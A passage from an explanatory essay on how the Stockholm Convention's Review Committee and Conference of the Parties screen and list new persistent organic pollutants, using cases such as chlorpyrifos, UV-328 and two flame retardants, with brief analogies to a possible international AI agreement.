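# How the Stockholm Convention Adds New Chemicals to Its Lists, and Whether the Procedure Could Work for AI

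## What the Stockholm Convention lists and who decides

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants is a treaty in which 186 parties (185 states and the European Union) have agreed to ban, restrict or reduce a list of toxic chemicals. A treaty that lists specific chemicals becomes outdated as manufacturers introduce new ones. World chemical production grows by about 3.5% a year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), a report from a service that follows UN environmental talks, and only a small fraction of the chemicals on the market have been assessed for risk.

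The usual solution is to amend the treaty, which takes years. Under Article 21 of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020), the parties can adopt an amendment by a three-fourths vote if they can't reach consensus. But the amendment takes effect only after three-fourths of the parties, or 140 of the 186, have ratified it, and then only for those that have. The Convention itself needed only 50 ratifications, yet it took three years to enter into force, from its adoption in May 2001 to May 2004.

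The negotiators therefore created a separate procedure for changing the lists. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all members, can add a chemical by amending an annex. A year after official notice, the addition binds every party that has not opted out or reserved the right to ratify each addition separately. The Conference has used this procedure to add more than 20 chemicals to the original 12. The procedure required governments to accept future duties about chemicals nobody had yet nominated. To balance this, the treaty itself sets criteria that experts must apply to each chemical before the Conference can vote on it.

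Drafters of an international AI agreement would face a more severe version of the same problem. They would have to name what the agreement controls, whether a class of model, a dangerous capability or an amount of computing power used in training, while developers release new models every few months. A capability that nobody had measured when governments signed could matter a great deal by the time the last of them ratified. The rules would always lag behind the technology if every change needed a new round of ratification, but few governments would be likely to join if an expert body could add whatever it liked. The Stockholm procedure is a compromise between these two options, and governments have used it for two decades, long enough to see where it gets stuck.

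### What makes a chemical a persistent organic pollutant

A persistent organic pollutant, or POP, is a carbon-based ("organic") chemical that lasts in the environment, builds up in living things, travels far from its source and does harm. DDT, an insecticide that farmers and health services sprayed in huge quantities after the Second World War, has all four properties. It breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat much more readily than in water, so an animal that eats contaminated prey stores the DDT, and concentrations rise at each step up the food chain. Birds of prey near the top laid eggs with shells too thin to survive.

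DDT is a subject for a treaty because it travels, so no government can keep it out by banning it at home. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Session of the Criteria Expert Group (CEG-1) for Persistent Organic Pollutants* (1998) covers a 1998 meeting at which Iceland's delegate reported DDT in Iceland, where nobody had ever used it. Migratory birds were part of the explanation, since falcons that preyed on seabirds also carried the chemicals. The delegate from China, which had prohibited DDT in 1983, described a survey that found pollution by organochlorines, the family that includes DDT, in the rivers of remote Tibetan highlands.

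The same meeting considered a borderline case, tributyl tin, which is used in paints that keep barnacles off ships' hulls. It is persistent, toxic and found around the world, but ships spread it, and the experts' mandate was to consider transport by air, water and migratory species. They left the matter to the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, which was already preparing a global ban. A chemical can therefore be harmful and widespread without counting as a POP, because the definition depends on how it travels from one country to another.

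### What each annex requires

Listing a chemical means adding it to one or more of three annexes, and the choice of annex settles what governments have to do.

Annex A lists chemicals for elimination. Each party must end their production, use, import and export, except for named uses covered by time-limited exemptions. The annex includes seven of the original pesticides, among them aldrin, dieldrin and toxaphene, and two industrial chemicals, hexachlorobenzene and the polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) once common in electrical equipment.

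Annex B lists chemicals to be restricted, and it was included in 2001 because of DDT. Several developing countries still relied on DDT against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. India's chemical manufacturers pointed this out in 1998, and African delegates warned that substitutes might cost more and protect people less well. Annex B lets parties keep making and using DDT to control disease-carrying insects and forbids making or using it for anything else.

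Annex C covers chemicals that form unintentionally. Dioxins and furans form when people burn waste or smelt metal, so banning production would not prevent them. Under Article 5, each party must draw up an action plan within two years of joining, estimate its releases, and, within four years, require new plants in the most polluting categories to use the best available techniques. The goal is continuing reduction and, "where feasible, ultimate elimination". Hexachlorobenzene and PCBs are in both Annex A and Annex C because industry manufactured them deliberately and combustion also produces them.

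Parties must find and safely manage wastes that contain a listed chemical, whichever annex it is in. They may still use small quantities of it for laboratory research. A party that exports an Annex A or B chemical to a country outside the Convention, for a use that is still allowed, must hold an annual certificate in which the importing country commits to minimising releases.

Article 3 also covers some chemicals that are not on the lists. It obliges any party that already screens new pesticides or industrial chemicals to regulate "with the aim of preventing" the production and use of new ones that have the characteristics of POPs under the treaty's criteria. The duty applies even before anyone has nominated the chemical for listing. Its weakness is that it binds only governments that have a screening scheme, and each of them applies the criteria for itself.

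### The Secretariat, the Committee and the Conference

Three bodies handle a nomination. The Secretariat, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides, organises meetings, circulates documents and checks that a nomination contains the required information. It has no say in whether a chemical is dangerous enough to list.

That judgement begins with the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, 31 experts who have met every year since 2005. Parties nominate them and the Conference appoints them. Article 19 describes them as "government-designated experts in chemical assessment or management", and the terms of reference in the Stockholm Convention's *SC-1/7*, a decision of the first Conference, add that appointments should take account of gender and the balance between kinds of expertise. Seats are divided among the five UN regions. The membership in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's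 *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) comprises eight from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, seven from Western Europe and similar countries (a group that includes Canada and New Zealand), five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Central and Eastern Europe. The Conference filled 15 of the seats in 2025. Members sign a declaration of interests before they take part, according to the Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members* page, and the Committee can call on a roster of outside specialists when it lacks knowledge of a substance. It tries to reach consensus but may vote by a two-thirds majority as a last resort.

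It is unclear how independent these government-designated experts are. At the 2025 meeting, China had both a member on the Committee and a separate government observer, and both doubted the evidence that a group of brominated dioxins travels far. They may simply have interpreted the data the same way. But the arrangement lets a government comment through both a scientific expert and a policy representative, and an outsider cannot easily tell where the expert's scientific judgment ends and government policy begins.

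At the Committee's 2025 meeting in Rome, 109 observers from 56 governments and organisations attended alongside 30 members. Observers can speak but not vote, and the treaty directs the Committee to invite information from them at each main stage. In the discussion of brominated dioxins, Russia's observer objected to relying on modelling, Austria's defended inferring toxicity from similar chemicals, and the International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), a campaigning organisation, presented its own measurements from food. IPEN has supplied research to the Committee since the beginning while also arguing for global bans. Industry has also attended as an observer since the treaty negotiations.

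The United States is an observer too. It signed the Convention but has never ratified it, so it cannot nominate a chemical, put an expert on the Committee or vote. It still takes part in the technical discussions. In 2025 its observer told the Committee that the evidence was good enough for the more heavily brominated dioxins and suggested narrowing the proposal to those.

Only the Conference of the Parties can list a chemical. It meets every two years, next in 2027 according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties*. Under Article 8, it must take "due account" of the Committee's recommendation and decide "in a precautionary manner", which leaves it free to depart from the advice. Lamin Jaiteh, the Committee's member from The Gambia, said in 2025 that the Committee recommends from a scientific perspective and that the Conference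 has political considerations of its own.

### How the criteria came to be in the treaty

The first 12 chemicals were chosen before this procedure existed. In 1995 UNEP's Governing Council asked for an assessment of a ready-made list of 12, which campaigners came to call the "dirty dozen". The next year, an expert meeting in Manila concluded that there was enough evidence for a binding treaty. In February 1997 the Council ordered negotiations to begin. In the same decision, it asked the negotiating committee to set up an expert group at its first meeting to develop "science-based criteria and a procedure" for identifying further chemicals.

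The negotiators intended the Criteria Expert Group to be a "small-sized body", according to UNEP's report of the group's first session. Its Thai hosts expected 40 to 60 people in Bangkok in October 1998, but more than 100 came, many of them policy officials rather than scientists. The turnout makes sense because, as Iceland's delegate pointed out, the criteria would determine whether the convention stayed confined to 12 chemicals or could take in others. Greenpeace wanted flexible criteria with a precautionary slant. The chemical industry's international council asked for a process that would single out a manageable number of substances. Many developing countries cared more about getting help with the initial 12.

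The group had a regional agreement to build on. Four months earlier, 32 countries and the European Community had signed a protocol on 16 such pollutants under the air pollution convention of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, a regional body that also includes the United States and Canada. Its members had agreed on criteria and a procedure for adding substances, and France proposed using those as the starting point. The European Commission (2003) describes the protocol's aim as concerning harm from long-range transport through the atmosphere, but Finland noted that the global group also had to cover water and migratory species. Cameroon added that numbers agreed for one region could only be indicative for the world. Much of the available data came from temperate countries, and chemicals can behave differently in tropical soils.

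A second session, in Vienna in June 1999, finished the work one session ahead of schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Session of the Criteria Expert Group (CEG-2) for Persistent Organic Pollutants* (1999) describes a draft with an article on listing and three annexes, recognisable as Annexes D, E and F of the final treaty. The experts left some points open, including whether a chemical should have to last two months or six in water, and co-chair Reiner Arndt said that only political negotiation could settle them. The disagreement was partly scientific, but the Bulletin also attributed it to governments that wanted the global numbers to match the ones they already used at home.

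They also argued over who should apply the criteria. Australia, supported by the Netherlands and Iceland, suggested separate committees for assessing risk, which it saw as science, and choosing controls, which it saw as policy. One delegate preferred a body outside the UN system, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Others worried about cost and delay. The final treaty gives both tasks to one committee, which decides whether a chemical warrants global action before it considers what controls would cost.

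The negotiators made the criteria harder to change than the lists. Adding a chemical requires at most a three-fourths vote. Amending Annexes D, E or F requires consensus, and the change binds every party with no right to opt out. Any single government can therefore block a change to the criteria, whether it would loosen or improve them. The power to block a loosening must have made it easier for governments to accept a list that others could lengthen by vote.

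Two chemicals were at the start of this process in September 2026. Norway had nominated decabromodiphenylethane and the European Union had nominated bis(2-ethylhexyl) tetrabromophthalate, both flame retardants common in plastics. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026) lists both for screening on the Committee's agenda that month. The agenda also included the brominated dioxins, which were one stage further along and which the Committee had failed to agree on the year before. The table shows the steps from nomination to binding law, using the numbering of Article 8 in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001).

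| Step | Who acts | Governing provision |
|---|---|---|
| Nominate a chemical | Any party | Article 8(1), Annex D |
| Check that the nomination is complete | Secretariat | Article 8(2), Annex D |
| Screen it against the criteria | Review Committee | Article 8(3)–(4), Annex D |
| Prepare a risk profile and decide whether global action is warranted | Review Committee, with information from parties and observers | Article 8(6)–(7), Annex E |
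| Evaluate possible controls, alternatives and costs | Review Committee, with information from parties and observers | Article 8(7)(a), Annex F |
| Recommend whether to consider listing, and in which annex | Review Committee | Article 8(9) |
| Decide on listing and control measures | Conference of the Parties | Articles 8(9) and 22(4); Annex A, B or C |
| Notify all parties of the amendment | UN Secretary-General, as depositary | Article 22(3)–(4) |
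| Become bound: after one year, or on ratifying the amendment | Each party, unless it opts out | Articles 22(3)–(4) and 25(4) |

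## Nominating a chemical and screening it against the criteria

Only a party, meaning a government or the European Union, can nominate a chemical. Under Article 8(1), it sends the Secretariat a proposal to list the chemical in one or more of the three annexes. Scientists, campaigners, companies and the Committee can't submit a proposal, but they can do much of the work of preparing one, because Annex D, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, lets a party "draw on technical expertise from any source".

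The proposal must identify the chemical by its names, registry number and molecular structure, and give evidence on its persistence, bioaccumulation, long-range transport and adverse effects. Where relevant, the evidence must also cover the chemical's breakdown products. The party must explain why it is concerned and why the chemical needs global control. It has to provide additional supporting data only "to the extent possible and taking into account its capabilities", which makes nomination easier for a government with few toxicologists.

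Under Article 8(2), the Secretariat checks that the proposal contains this information and forwards it to the Committee. Article 8(3) requires the Committee to apply the screening criteria "in a flexible and transparent way". If the Committee is satisfied that the chemical meets them, it publishes its evaluation and invites parties and observers to send information for the next stage, the risk profile. Otherwise, it sets the proposal aside.

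If the Committee rejects a proposal at this stage, Article 8(5) lets any party resubmit it, with the party's concerns and a justification for a second look. If the Committee sets it aside again, the party can challenge the decision before the Conference, which may let the review go ahead. The Conference must base its decision on the same Annex D criteria and take the Committee's evaluation into account. A government that thinks the Committee was wrong to pass a chemical has no equivalent appeal and has to make its case again at the later stages.

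### The four tests in Annex D

Annex D sets numbers for three of the four properties, and each number has alternatives.

| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that can satisfy the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify consideration |
| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, log Kow above 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high accumulation in other species or high toxicity; monitoring data from living things |
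| Long-range environmental transport | Half-life in air above two days, for a chemical that moves significantly through the air | Levels of potential concern measured far from the source; monitoring data showing that transport by air, water or migratory species may have occurred |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data indicating the potential for it |

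A half-life is the time it takes for half of a chemical to disappear. If a chemical has a half-life of two months in water, about 1.6% of a single release is left after a year. With a half-life of six months in soil, a quarter is left. The experts had left the limit for water open in 1999, and it ended up at the shorter of the two options, which more chemicals can meet.

The bioconcentration factor is the concentration of a chemical in an animal divided by the concentration in the surrounding water, when the animal absorbs the chemical only from the water. Laboratories usually measure it in fish. The bioaccumulation factor also includes what the animal takes in with its food. At the threshold, a fish contains 5,000 times as much of the chemical as an equal weight of the surrounding water.

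Log Kow is a cheaper substitute for measuring accumulation directly, and it needs no animals. A chemist shakes the chemical with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, and measures how it divides between them. The scale is logarithmic, so a log Kow of 5 means the concentration in the octanol is 100,000 times that in the water. Log Kow shows how much more readily a chemical dissolves in fat than in water, but not whether an animal's gut absorbs it or its liver breaks it down, which is why Annex D allows it only when nobody has measured accumulation directly.

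The test for air is meant to identify chemicals that can travel far. A steady wind of 20 kilometres an hour covers almost 1,000 kilometres in two days, and half of a chemical that just reaches the threshold would remain after that time. The chemical must also be able to come back down, since this route requires "the potential for transfer to a receiving environment". A gas that drifted around the world and broke down in the atmosphere without settling would not qualify.

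A chemical has to satisfy the criteria for all four properties, but for each property one kind of evidence is enough. The numerical thresholds therefore give governments and manufacturers a fair idea of what will pass, while a chemical that misses a threshold can still meet the criterion on other evidence. An AI agreement that used an amount of training compute as its threshold might need a similar alternative. Without one, it would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute until the parties changed the threshold.

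### What flexibility means in practice

The Committee tested the limits of this flexibility in January 2022 with chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that the EU had banned and then nominated. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *17th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022) reports that Valentina Bertato, the member from Belgium, presented values on both sides of the thresholds. The bioconcentration factor in fish ranged from 440 to 5,100 and the log Kow from 4.7 to 5.2. One study found a half-life of 144 days in sediment without oxygen, about five weeks short of the threshold. Results for water and soil varied widely, and Bertato argued that they probably overstated how fast the chemical degrades, because some of it had evaporated. Models did not predict long-range transport, but researchers had found chlorpyrifos in Arctic air, snow, sea ice and animals, more often and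 at higher concentrations than other pesticides in the same studies.

Jianxin Hu, the member from China, said that the chemical was highly toxic but did not appear to meet the criteria for persistence or bioaccumulation, and that all the criteria were equally important. The US observer worried that adjusting measured half-lives would set a precedent. Ved Prakash Mishra, the member from India, pointed to the short half-life in air and wanted research into how the chemical travels before the Committee concluded that it does.

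Peter Dawson, the interim chair, replied that the treaty separates the tests for transport with the word "or", so a chemical doesn't have to pass them all. Fifteen members spoke in favour of moving on. Mishra objected again, this time about bioaccumulation, and Dawson offered to include members' comments in the meeting report. The Committee then adopted the decision by consensus. It doesn't always reach consensus at the screening stage. In 2008 it passed endosulfan, another insecticide, by a majority vote.

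Dawson's answer on transport is convincing. The half-life in air only predicts whether a chemical will reach remote places, so if researchers find it there, with no local use to explain it, the prediction matters little. The case on bioaccumulation was weaker. Bertato argued that even moderate accumulation is a serious concern in a chemical this toxic, and Annex D does allow high toxicity as a reason for concern about bioaccumulation. But the same toxicity also satisfies the criterion for adverse effects, so the same evidence counts toward two criteria, and Hu's complaint that the criteria should carry equal weight seems fair.

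The Committee can also be flexible when a study ends before the threshold for persistence. At the same meeting, the UK nominated a group of chlorinated paraffins, industrial chemicals made by adding chlorine to oil-based compounds. An unpublished study had found no observable breakdown in sediment after 120 days and concluded that significant degradation by day 180 was very unlikely. The UK relied on this conclusion as evidence of persistence. According to the campaigning group Pesticide Action Network, the Committee had earlier accepted evidence from cold regions alone as showing that the pesticide dicofol was persistent.

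The transparency requirement limits this freedom a little, because the Committee has to publish the evaluation it relied on. For chlorpyrifos, the Stockholm Convention Secretariat (2022) informed parties and observers that the Committee was satisfied that the chemical met the criteria, "as set out in the evaluation contained in the annex to that decision". A government that disagrees can at least see which route the Committee used for each property and challenge the evidence at the next stage.

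### UV-328 and the question of plastic debris

UV-328 is an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. Switzerland nominated it in 2020, and in January 2021 the Committee agreed that it met the Annex D criteria, though members still had questions about whether transport by plastic in the ocean and by seabirds counted as long-range transport. A year later, Andreas Buser, a Swiss observer who drafted the risk profile, set out the evidence in more detail and showed how the chemical compares with each threshold.

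UV-328 met the numerical criterion for persistence on the basis of data from a different chemical. Buser reported a half-life above six months in sediment for a compound with a similar structure and inferred that UV-328 would behave the same way. Toxicologists call this read-across. It is common when nobody has tested the chemical itself, and its reliability depends on how similar the two molecules are.

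The chemical's test result also exceeded the numerical threshold for bioaccumulation after adjustment to a standard fat content. Laboratories make this adjustment so that results are comparable, because a fat-soluble chemical builds up more in a fatty animal than in a lean one. Buser supported the result with other evidence, including a Japanese study that found higher concentrations in finless porpoises than in the animals they eat.

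The criterion for adverse effects sets no numerical threshold. Buser cited damage to the liver and kidneys and effects on reproduction. Hu later objected that the studies had used high concentrations. This objection is weak at the screening stage, because data indicating a potential for damage are enough. It is stronger at the next stage, when the Committee must consider the harm that transport is likely to cause.

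The case for long-range transport rested on other evidence. Researchers had found UV-328 in Arctic wildlife, including seabird eggs, and in birds on remote islands in the southern hemisphere. One study concluded that the birds had probably absorbed it from plastic they had swallowed, because their prey did not contain matching concentrations and the birds with the most UV-328 had plastic in their stomachs. Other experiments and monitoring showed that UV-328 leaches from plastic into seawater slowly or hardly at all, so a plastic fragment could drift for a long time and still contain most of its UV-328.

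Annex D refers to transport "via air, water or migratory species", and the dispute over UV-328 was about whether plastic debris counts. In 1998 the experts had left tributyl tin to the shipping regulator because ships spread it. Floating debris falls between a ship and a dissolved chemical, since water carries it but it is also a discarded manufactured object. The European Chemical Industry Council said that counting debris would shift the Convention from examining chemicals to examining products. The American Chemistry Council wanted a separate agreement on plastics, and Australia's observer also thought the Convention should keep its focus on chemicals. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents people who live where much of this pollution ends up, answered that plastics do bring UV-328 to the Arctic.

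The chemical industry had reason to worry about the precedent. In a presentation on national plans for these pollutants, Weber cites a 2023 report for UNEP that found more than 13,000 chemicals in plastics, including 5,776 additives. If drifting plastic counts as transport, many of those additives could pass one of the four tests just by being in a product that floats. But they would still have to persist, accumulate and do harm, and most would presumably fail at least one of those tests.

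The Committee didn't need to settle the question to pass UV-328. A chemical can meet the transport criterion if researchers measure worrying levels far from the sources of its release, however it got there. An opponent could still argue that a plastic fragment on an Arctic beach is itself the source, which would make the pollution local. The Committee agreed in 2021 to prepare guidance on long-range transport, and in 2022 the supporters of listing UV-328 compromised by dropping marine plastics from the risk profile's concluding statement. The Conference listed the chemical in 2023 and reopened the listing in 2025.

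### The two flame retardants nominated for 2026

The nominations on the agenda in September 2026 also concerned plastic additives. Norway proposed decabromodiphenylethane (DBDPE), whose molecule closely resembles that of decaBDE, a flame retardant that the Conference listed in 2017. Norway had also nominated decaBDE, according to *decabromodiphenyl ether*, the screening decision of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* summarises Norway's case for listing DBDPE. Manufacturers have increased production of DBDPE over the past decade, largely as a replacement for decaBDE, and use it in electronics, vehicles, building materials and textiles. The EU alone imports between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year. In 2025 the EU identified DBDPE as very persistent and very bioaccumulative.

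The EU nominated bis(2-ethylhexyl) tetrabromophthalate (TBPH), which manufacturers add to cable insulation, upholstery foam and construction materials. EU companies make or import 100 to 1,000 tonnes of it a year. Sweden's *Annex XV report* (2022) contains the most complete published values and argues for identifying TBPH as a substance of very high concern under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law.

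TBPH meets the persistence criterion. In an outdoor experiment that imitated a natural body of water, its half-life in sediment was more than 200 days, above the threshold of about 180. The study did not follow a standard test guideline, but in a separate laboratory test only 7% of the chemical degraded in 28 days.

Bioaccumulation is harder to judge. TBPH has a measured log Kow of 10.2, so its concentration in octanol is about 16 billion times its concentration in water, far above the threshold. But when researchers fed it to fish, the fish ended up with only 2% to 4% of the concentration in their food. Sweden says that the gut absorbs TBPH poorly and that the very high doses in the food may have reduced absorption further. What the fish did absorb stayed in them, with half-lives of about 16 and 22 days. Sweden also put the results from one study through 15 models that estimate a bioconcentration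 factor, and 14 gave values above 5,000. According to the report, however, TBPH is too fat-soluble for the models' intended range. A sceptic on the Committee could fairly say that the direct measurements conflict with the calculations.

A model predicts that TBPH has a half-life of 5.8 hours as a gas, far short of the two days required by the numerical test for transport. Sweden argued that this figure has little relevance because TBPH hardly evaporates and clings to airborne particles, which probably protect it from breaking down. Researchers have found TBPH on the Tibetan Plateau and in Arctic wildlife. The Committee accepted the same combination of a short half-life in air and findings in remote places for chlorpyrifos.

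At the screening stage, the Committee was deciding only whether to draft a fuller risk profile for each chemical, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin explained before the meeting. It could not ban either one at this stage. The Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, the official page for the session of 21 to 25 September, describes both proposals and announces a briefing on the outcomes, but does not give the Committee's decision on either chemical. The earlier cases suggest that both had a good chance of passing, and that the most likely point of dispute was the accumulation of TBPH in fish.

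### How governments decide what to nominate

Many more chemicals appear to meet the criteria than governments have nominated. Weber reports that scientists screened about 100,000 chemicals in databases against the Annex D criteria and identified 574 potential POPs. A search that large has to rely heavily on estimated properties, so the Committee would probably reject some of the 574 on closer inspection. Even so, the number is far larger than the Conference's list, and the Committee never considers a chemical that no government nominates.

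A nomination can need political agreement before it reaches the Secretariat. The European Commission published its proposal to nominate TBPH on 4 February 2026 and planned to send the nomination in April, according to CDX's *EU Proposes Global Ban on TBPH Flame Retardant Under Stockholm Convention* (2026), a notice from a compliance software company. The member states first had to agree in the Council. pinfa's *Proposed POPs listing for TBPH* (2026), from an association of companies that make competing flame retardants without bromine, reports that the Commission described TBPH as toxic and subject to long-range transport. The EU had not needed to show either when it found TBPH very persistent and very bioaccumulative, so the Commission had to make a broader case under the Convention than under EU law.

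Around the time of the 2025 Conference, the EU dropped a plan to nominate three siloxanes, D4, D5 and D6, which companies use in cosmetics and to make silicones. The EU had identified all three as substances of very high concern in 2018, and the Commission later proposed nominating them under the Convention. BASA, a trade association for adhesives and sealants, reported the decision in *Proposal to nominal D4, D5 & D6 as persistent organic pollutants*, without giving reasons. The reasons may have been partly scientific. Siloxanes evaporate easily and can drift to remote regions, but the test for transport requires that they settle there, and it is debatable how much does. The economic stakes were also high, because so many products contain silicones.

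The EU decided not to nominate the siloxanes, so the Committee never examined the evidence. If the Committee had rejected them, it would have had to publish an evaluation, and the EU could have resubmitted the proposal and eventually appealed to the Conference. When a party decides not to nominate a chemical, there is no Committee decision to appeal. Any other party could still nominate the siloxanes, which is the main safeguard against one government's reluctance. But some government would need both the expertise and the will to do so after the EU, which has far more resources than most parties, decided against it.

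### Using the criteria before a chemical is listed

The Annex D criteria can have some effect without a nomination, because Article 3 also requires governments to use them at home. Besides the duty on new chemicals in paragraph 3, a party with a scheme for assessing pesticides or industrial chemicals already in use must, "where appropriate", take the criteria into consideration under paragraph 4.

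Paragraph 4 is much weaker than the duty on new chemicals. A government has to consider the criteria only when it thinks doing so is appropriate, and it doesn't have to restrict a chemical that meets them. Paragraph 4 is probably weaker because refusing a new chemical means that a company loses a product it hasn't started selling, whereas banning one in use disrupts factories and supply chains that already depend on it.

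Australia's treatment of DBDPE shows what the paragraph can achieve when a government acts. According to IChEMS, the country's standard for managing industrial chemicals, the national assessment scheme found that DBDPE met the Annex D screening criteria, although the Convention did not list it. By the time Norway nominated DBDPE, Australia and Canada had both adopted or announced prohibitions with exemptions. National assessments like this also make a later nomination easier, since much of the evidence has already been gathered. But a prohibition in Australia doesn't stop factories elsewhere from making DBDPE, and China still produces it in large quantities.

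## Deciding whether a chemical warrants global action

A chemical that passes the screening looks like a persistent organic pollutant, but the Committee must still decide whether it is likely to do enough harm, far from where people release it, to justify controls in every country. Under Article 8(7), the test is whether long-range transport is likely to lead to "significant adverse human health and/or environmental effects ...".

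This test is harder to meet than screening. Screening under Annex D requires only data that indicate a potential for damage. Here the harm must be significant and result from long-range transport, so poisoning next to the factory doesn't count. But the harm only has to be likely, and the words "and/or" mean that harm to wildlife is enough, even without evidence of harm to people. The committee doesn't consider cost at this stage.

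### What goes into a risk profile

The Committee bases its decision on a risk profile, and Annex E lists what the profile should contain. The profile examines the four properties from Annex D in more depth and adds information that a nomination often lacks: where companies make the chemical and how much, what they use it for, how much escapes into the environment, and how much people and animals take in, particularly through long-range transport. It should also assess the harm in detail, including interactions with other chemicals, and report what monitoring programmes and national regulators have found.

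The profile has to include all this only "as far as possible", so a gap doesn't invalidate it. Annex E is stricter about bioaccumulation, and requires a bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor based on measured values unless the Committee judges that monitoring data can take its place. A log Kow value, which can be enough at screening, is therefore not enough at this stage. That could hinder a proposal to list TBPH, the flame retardant with a very high log Kow that fish hardly absorbed in feeding experiments.

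A working group writes the profile between the annual meetings. One did so for the brominated and mixed dioxins, which form when people burn waste or process plastics containing brominated flame retardants. Switzerland proposed them in May 2024, according to the POPs Review Committee's *Draft risk profile*, and they passed screening that September. Lamin Jaiteh, the member from The Gambia, chaired the working group, and Andreas Buser, by then the Swiss member, drafted the text.

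The Secretariat asks parties and observers for information before the group writes its draft, and for comments afterwards. Governments then pass the requests on within their own countries. The UK government's *Impact assessment*, for example, relayed the Committee's request for data on the dioxins' adverse effects. After the group revised its draft, the Secretariat sent out a new invitation on 2 March 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Call for information and follow-up to the twenty-first meeting*. The UK government gathered comments again, and its *Further background information revised draft risk profile* explained to potential respondents which compounds the draft covered.

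Buser had also drafted the profile of UV-328, another Swiss nomination. Having an expert from the nominating country write the draft is practical because that country has already collected much of the evidence, but the drafter may have a stake in the outcome. The main checks are that other governments and industry comment on the text and that the whole Committee has to adopt it.

### How much proof the treaty requires

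Article 8(7) adds that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding". Under this version of the precautionary principle, members can't block a chemical merely because the research is incomplete, as it nearly always is. But the rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The Committee still has to find that significant harm is likely, and a member who sincerely thinks the evidence doesn't show this can object without breaking the rule.

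The Committee usually infers the need for global action from a chemical's properties. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members typically judge persistence, bioaccumulation, transport and toxicity separately. If a chemical has all four properties, they conclude that it will affect people and animals far from its source, and that global action is therefore warranted.

A more demanding approach would require researchers to show that the chemical left a distant source, reached a particular place, and entered the animals or people there in amounts that harm them. Regulators often express the last step as a risk quotient, the estimated exposure divided by the highest level thought to be safe. If falcon eggs in the Arctic contained 2 micrograms of a chemical per kilogram and the safe level was 10, the quotient would be 0.2. Regulators generally start to worry when it reaches 1.

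A low quotient is less reassuring for a persistent chemical than for one that breaks down. The concentration can keep rising as long as releases continue, so eggs with 2 micrograms today might contain 10 in a few decades. A ban at that point would take many years to bring the level down. A safe level is also hard to determine for a wild falcon that carries dozens of other pollutants. Long-serving Committee members consider the full chain nearly impossible to demonstrate, and one could recall only one listed chemical for which the evidence was conclusive.

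The demand for a link has some basis in the treaty, which requires the harm to come about "as a result of" transport. A chemical could have all four properties but reach the Arctic in amounts too small to cause such harm. Inferring harm from the four properties means assuming this is unlikely for any chemical that persists and accumulates. That assumption seems sensible, but it could be wrong for a particular chemical.

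This choice would matter more in an AI agreement. Evaluators can test whether a model gives useful help with making a pathogen and find out how widely the model is available. If the agreement also required evidence that a model had contributed to an outbreak, countries could act only after the harm it was meant to prevent had occurred.

### Voting and waiting

If the Committee can't reach consensus, it votes, and Article 19 requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 31 members vote, 21 must be in favour. UN bodies don't normally count abstentions as votes, so abstentions can make the number needed much lower.

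Endosulfan is the clearest example of the Committee using this power. The Committee passed the insecticide at the screening stage by majority vote in 2008, and later adopted the risk profile and the recommendation to list it the same way. India, a major producer, opposed the listing, but the Conference added endosulfan to Annex A in 2011, with exemptions for particular crops and pests. Overruling a minority in the Committee did not stop governments from agreeing later, though it might have if India had been less willing to accept exemptions.

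The Committee instead deferred its decision on chlorpyrifos. When it considered the draft risk profile in September 2022, some members questioned how severe the adverse effects were, a narrower objection than those recorded at the screening stage. The Committee adopted the profile in October 2023 and recommended listing in 2024, and the Conference listed chlorpyrifos in 2025.

The Bulletin's history of the review mentions no new study that settled the question of severity. More evidence may have persuaded the doubters, or they may have accepted different wording or decided to save their objections for the debate on exemptions. The delay did not change the earliest possible date for a vote on listing, which was 2025. Even if the Committee had adopted the profile in 2022, it would have had to evaluate controls at its next meeting, in October 2023, and the Conference had already met that May.

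The wait can also be much longer. The Committee decided at its second meeting, in 2006, to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, but did not recommend listing them until its twelfth meeting, in 2016.

Article 8(7) gives the Committee two options, letting the proposal proceed or setting it aside, and doesn't mention deferral. If the Committee sets a proposal aside at this stage, a party can ask the Conference to have the Committee gather more information for up to a year and reconsider. If the Committee sets it aside again, the party can challenge the decision, and the Conference can send the chemical forward itself. A party can't take these steps after a deferral, because there is no decision to challenge. A minority that prevents consensus can therefore delay a proposal without having to defend a rejection before the Conference, unless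 the rest of the Committee is willing to vote.

### The brominated dioxins

In October 2025 the Committee spent most of a week on the draft profile for brominated and mixed dioxins and couldn't agree. Its members had expected these chemicals to be fairly easy. Chlorinated dioxins, which are close relatives, have been on the list since 2001, and most measures that reduce one kind would also reduce the other.

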